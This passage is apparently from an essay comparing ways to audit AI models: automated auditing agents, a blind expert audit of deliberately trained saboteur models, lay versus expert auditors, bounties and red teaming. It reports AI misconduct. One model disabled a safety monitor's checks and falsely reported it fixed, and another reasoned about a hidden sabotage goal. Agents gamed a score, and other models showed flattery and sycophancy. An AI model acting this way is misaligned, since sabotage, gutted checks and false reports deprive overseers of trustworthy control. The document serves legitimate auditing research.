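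The invented situations can also look artificial. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) identifies this as a key limitation, because the auditor may contradict itself or reveal that the situation is a test. Several newer methods address this. Gram instructs the auditor to observe the model instead of trying to provoke it. LURE replays a real agent session, then adds one request that tests the agent's behaviour. Continuation audits start from real, public coding sessions.

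### A human auditor with two hours

A test at Anthropic shows what one specialist can add to an automated audit. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and prepared two harmless ones for comparison. Petri, an automated auditor, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to classify the models without knowing which were which. He got all five right, which someone guessing by coin toss would do about once in 32 tries.

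Petri's own reports and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging the scores obscured it. As an invented example, suppose 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 9 for sabotage instead of the usual 2. The average rises by 20 × 7/2,000, or 0.07, which is easy to mistake for noise. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

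This is good evidence that a person was useful, but the person was an expert. In one transcript, a model that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor changed the monitor's code so that it checked for nothing, then reported that the monitor was fixed. A reader who can't program might have believed the report. In another transcript, the model's reasoning mentioned a "hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic", which anyone could have noticed.

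The test was also easier than some real audits would be, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. But it was harder in another respect, because the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones. Treutlein and colleagues say that Petri's scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

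### Students and experts using the same tool

None of these tests compares lay auditors with experts. Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2026) included both in a study of Vipera, a tool for auditing image generators. Vipera arranges the contents of many pictures in a tree, counts features such as the apparent gender of doctors, and suggests what to examine next. Twenty students and four expert auditors each spent 15 minutes auditing Stable Diffusion XL with each of three versions of the tool.

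Huang and colleagues identified six sources of insight: the pictures, the tree, the AI's suggestions, comparisons between prompts, personal experience and luck. They report no significant differences in how the students and the experts combined these sources. One expert relied heavily on looking at the pictures, although the researchers had assumed experts would prefer more advanced techniques.

That finding, based on interviews and observation, is about how people worked. The study did not test whether the students' findings were as accurate, serious or useful as the experts'. Four experts are also too few to rule out large differences. Even if all four had relied on a source that only ten of the 20 students used, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The students also weren't ordinary users, since nine were doctoral students and participants, including the experts,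 rated their familiarity with AI auditing at about 3 out of 5 on average.

The students and experts had no particular stake in the system, and their notes show that almost all of them paid a lot of attention to picture quality, such as distorted faces or a hand with six fingers. Some noticed racial bias or a lack of variety. Many saw that the AI had labelled pictures wrongly, but only about half of those tried to correct the errors, and many ended up trusting the wrong results.

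A better comparison would give lay people and experts the same models with known flaws, the same time and the same tools, and have judges score their findings without knowing who wrote them. AuditBench's public models would suit this if the test also included some harmless models. Earlier comparisons of crowdworkers or teenagers with researchers tested narrower skills, such as labelling and counting.

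### The routes side by side

The table compares the routes by what they find, how strong their evidence is, how much they cost, and how likely they are to lead to a fix.

| Route | Failures it finds | Strength of evidence | Cost | Chance of a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining or labelling components | Cues that a model responds to, including ones it shouldn't use | Can be good for what activates a component, weak for its effect | $2,160 to test 1,000 explanations in one study | Low until a specialist changes the model |
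| Audits by users | Stereotypes, bad advice and other harms that people notice in use | One example can prove a fault, but a claim about a pattern needs a larger test | Mostly users' unpaid time | High for some well-known complaints, low for many others |
| Donated records | Patterns across many people | Strong for donors, weak for everyone else | Software, staff and donors' privacy | Low if the company disputes the finding |
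| Public red teaming | Failures the organiser asked for | Good that a failure can happen, weak on how often | Staff, judges and prizes | Unclear, since few events track repairs |
| Bounties | Flaws the rules pay for | Strong if staff can reproduce the flaw | $250 to $50,000 per reward in OpenAI's safety programmes | Good when the flaw has a clear repair |
| Specialists with access to internals | Causes, and some hidden objectives | Strong when they change a component and use controls | Hours to weeks of expert time | Good if they work with the developer |
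| Automated agents | Failures that their instructions lead them to | Repeatable, but a person must check the results | Low per attempt | Depends on who reads the results |

The ratings for the chance of a fix are the least certain, because they are based on only a few cases. Twitter dropped its automatic crop after users complained, even though the measured bias was small. Shipt's workers had stronger evidence about their own pay but no power to change the formula. The auditor in Anthropic's blind test wrote that he "would try hard to block broad deployment" of the saboteurs, and someone in his position can influence a release directly. A company may therefore act sooner on weak evidence from insiders or a large public complaint than on strong evidence from outsiders with little influence.

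The work each method requires is also hard to compare, because the easiest way of finding possible failures may leave the most work for whoever verifies them. Anthropic's third auditing agent, which holds hundreds of test conversations in parallel, found seven of ten implanted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Checking one harmful reply reported by a user may take less work than checking a thousand flagged by an agent.

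### Do affected people see harms that others miss?

The best argument for this view is that an auditor can search only for harms somebody has thought of. A judge model scores transcripts against a list of bad behaviours, so it will probably miss any harm not listed. In the study of disabled people mentioned earlier, 25 participants reviewed generated pictures, and Huang and colleagues say the participants found stereotypes beyond those on existing lists. OpenAI's release tests likewise did not check for sycophancy before users complained about GPT-4o.

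Knowledge of a subject can matter as much as being personally affected. Park and colleagues cite foraging books sold on Amazon, apparently written by AI, that contained advice to identify mushrooms by smell or taste. Foraging experts consider this advice life-threatening, but it might sound reasonable to someone who has never picked a mushroom.

AuditBench weakens the argument for involving non-experts when the harms are already familiar. Its agent reliably identified flattery and attempts to make users emotionally attached, using only ordinary chat. Users might report these behaviours, and an agent can now search for them at any time. But researchers chose all 14 behaviours, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would recognise a harm that nobody had described.

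The study of disabled reviewers shows that the existing lists were incomplete, but not that specialists would have missed the stereotypes in the same pictures. The claim also may not extend to users in general, since Vipera participants without a stake often looked at picture quality first. Affected people also can't see everything that affects them. For example, a user who asks an AuditBench model for feedback couldn't tell that it praises Anthropic's researchers more.

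### Do internals need specialists?

Some flaws may never appear in ordinary conversation, or may appear only under conditions that nobody thinks to try. Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for traces of such flaws directly. They can also test causes, as in the CV example, where two features had the same label and only ablation distinguished them. The result of Anthropic's game and the failure of simple black-box methods on the replica both support the view that access to internals helps auditors find flaws.

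AuditBench seems to contradict Anthropic's game, since the best tools in AuditBench didn't use model internals. One possible reason is how the models learned their behaviour. The training data in Anthropic's game included documents about the biases of reward models, and AuditBench's internal tools helped most with models trained on documents, but little or not at all with models trained on example conversations. The agent may also have used the tools badly, and a skilled person might have got more from them. The sandbagging game shows that skill and access together aren't always enough.

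Specialists are needed to design and interpret most causal tests, but a causal test isn't always the best way to find a flaw. Non-experts can do part of the work, such as judging which features to switch off, as one person did in the earlier experiment with biographies. This requires careful reading but no programming, and for a hospital's model, a nurse might judge the features better than an engineer.

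### Will automation replace most volunteers?

Automation has already replaced many non-experts in interpretability, where machines now write most neuron explanations. In auditing, Park and colleagues give several reasons to automate. A fixed group of people can't cover an unlimited range of inputs, most organisations lack the expertise for red teaming, and automation spares people from inventing and reading disturbing material. Auditing agents should also improve as the models behind them do. The results from 2025 and from a small model like Haiku 4.5 probably understate what the strongest current models could achieve.

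Agents do best when a program can measure success. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to get a strong model to learn as much as possible from a weaker one. On a scale where 1 is the strong model's full ability, the agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. This was a research task, not an audit, but it suggests that volunteers who compete on a clear score, as in Neuronpedia's game, will be easy to replace with agents.

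The same experiment suggests that the agents' advantage may be limited. They repeatedly tried to game the score, and their best method produced no significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to Claude Sonnet 4. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers the task unusually well suited to automation because it had one objective measure of success. There is no such measure for whether a reply demeans somebody, and an agent rewarded for finding harm could learn to report whatever its judge accepts as harm.

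Volunteers who write explanations or try well-known attacks are therefore the most likely to be replaced. People who supply records of real use are harder to replace, and newer audits may increase the demand for them. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* starts from public coding sessions because an auditor can't invent anything as realistic. Companies have their own records, and Anthropic used internal coding sessions in the same way to audit its model Mythos 5. Outside auditors usually can't see those sessions, so they depend on what people publish or donate.
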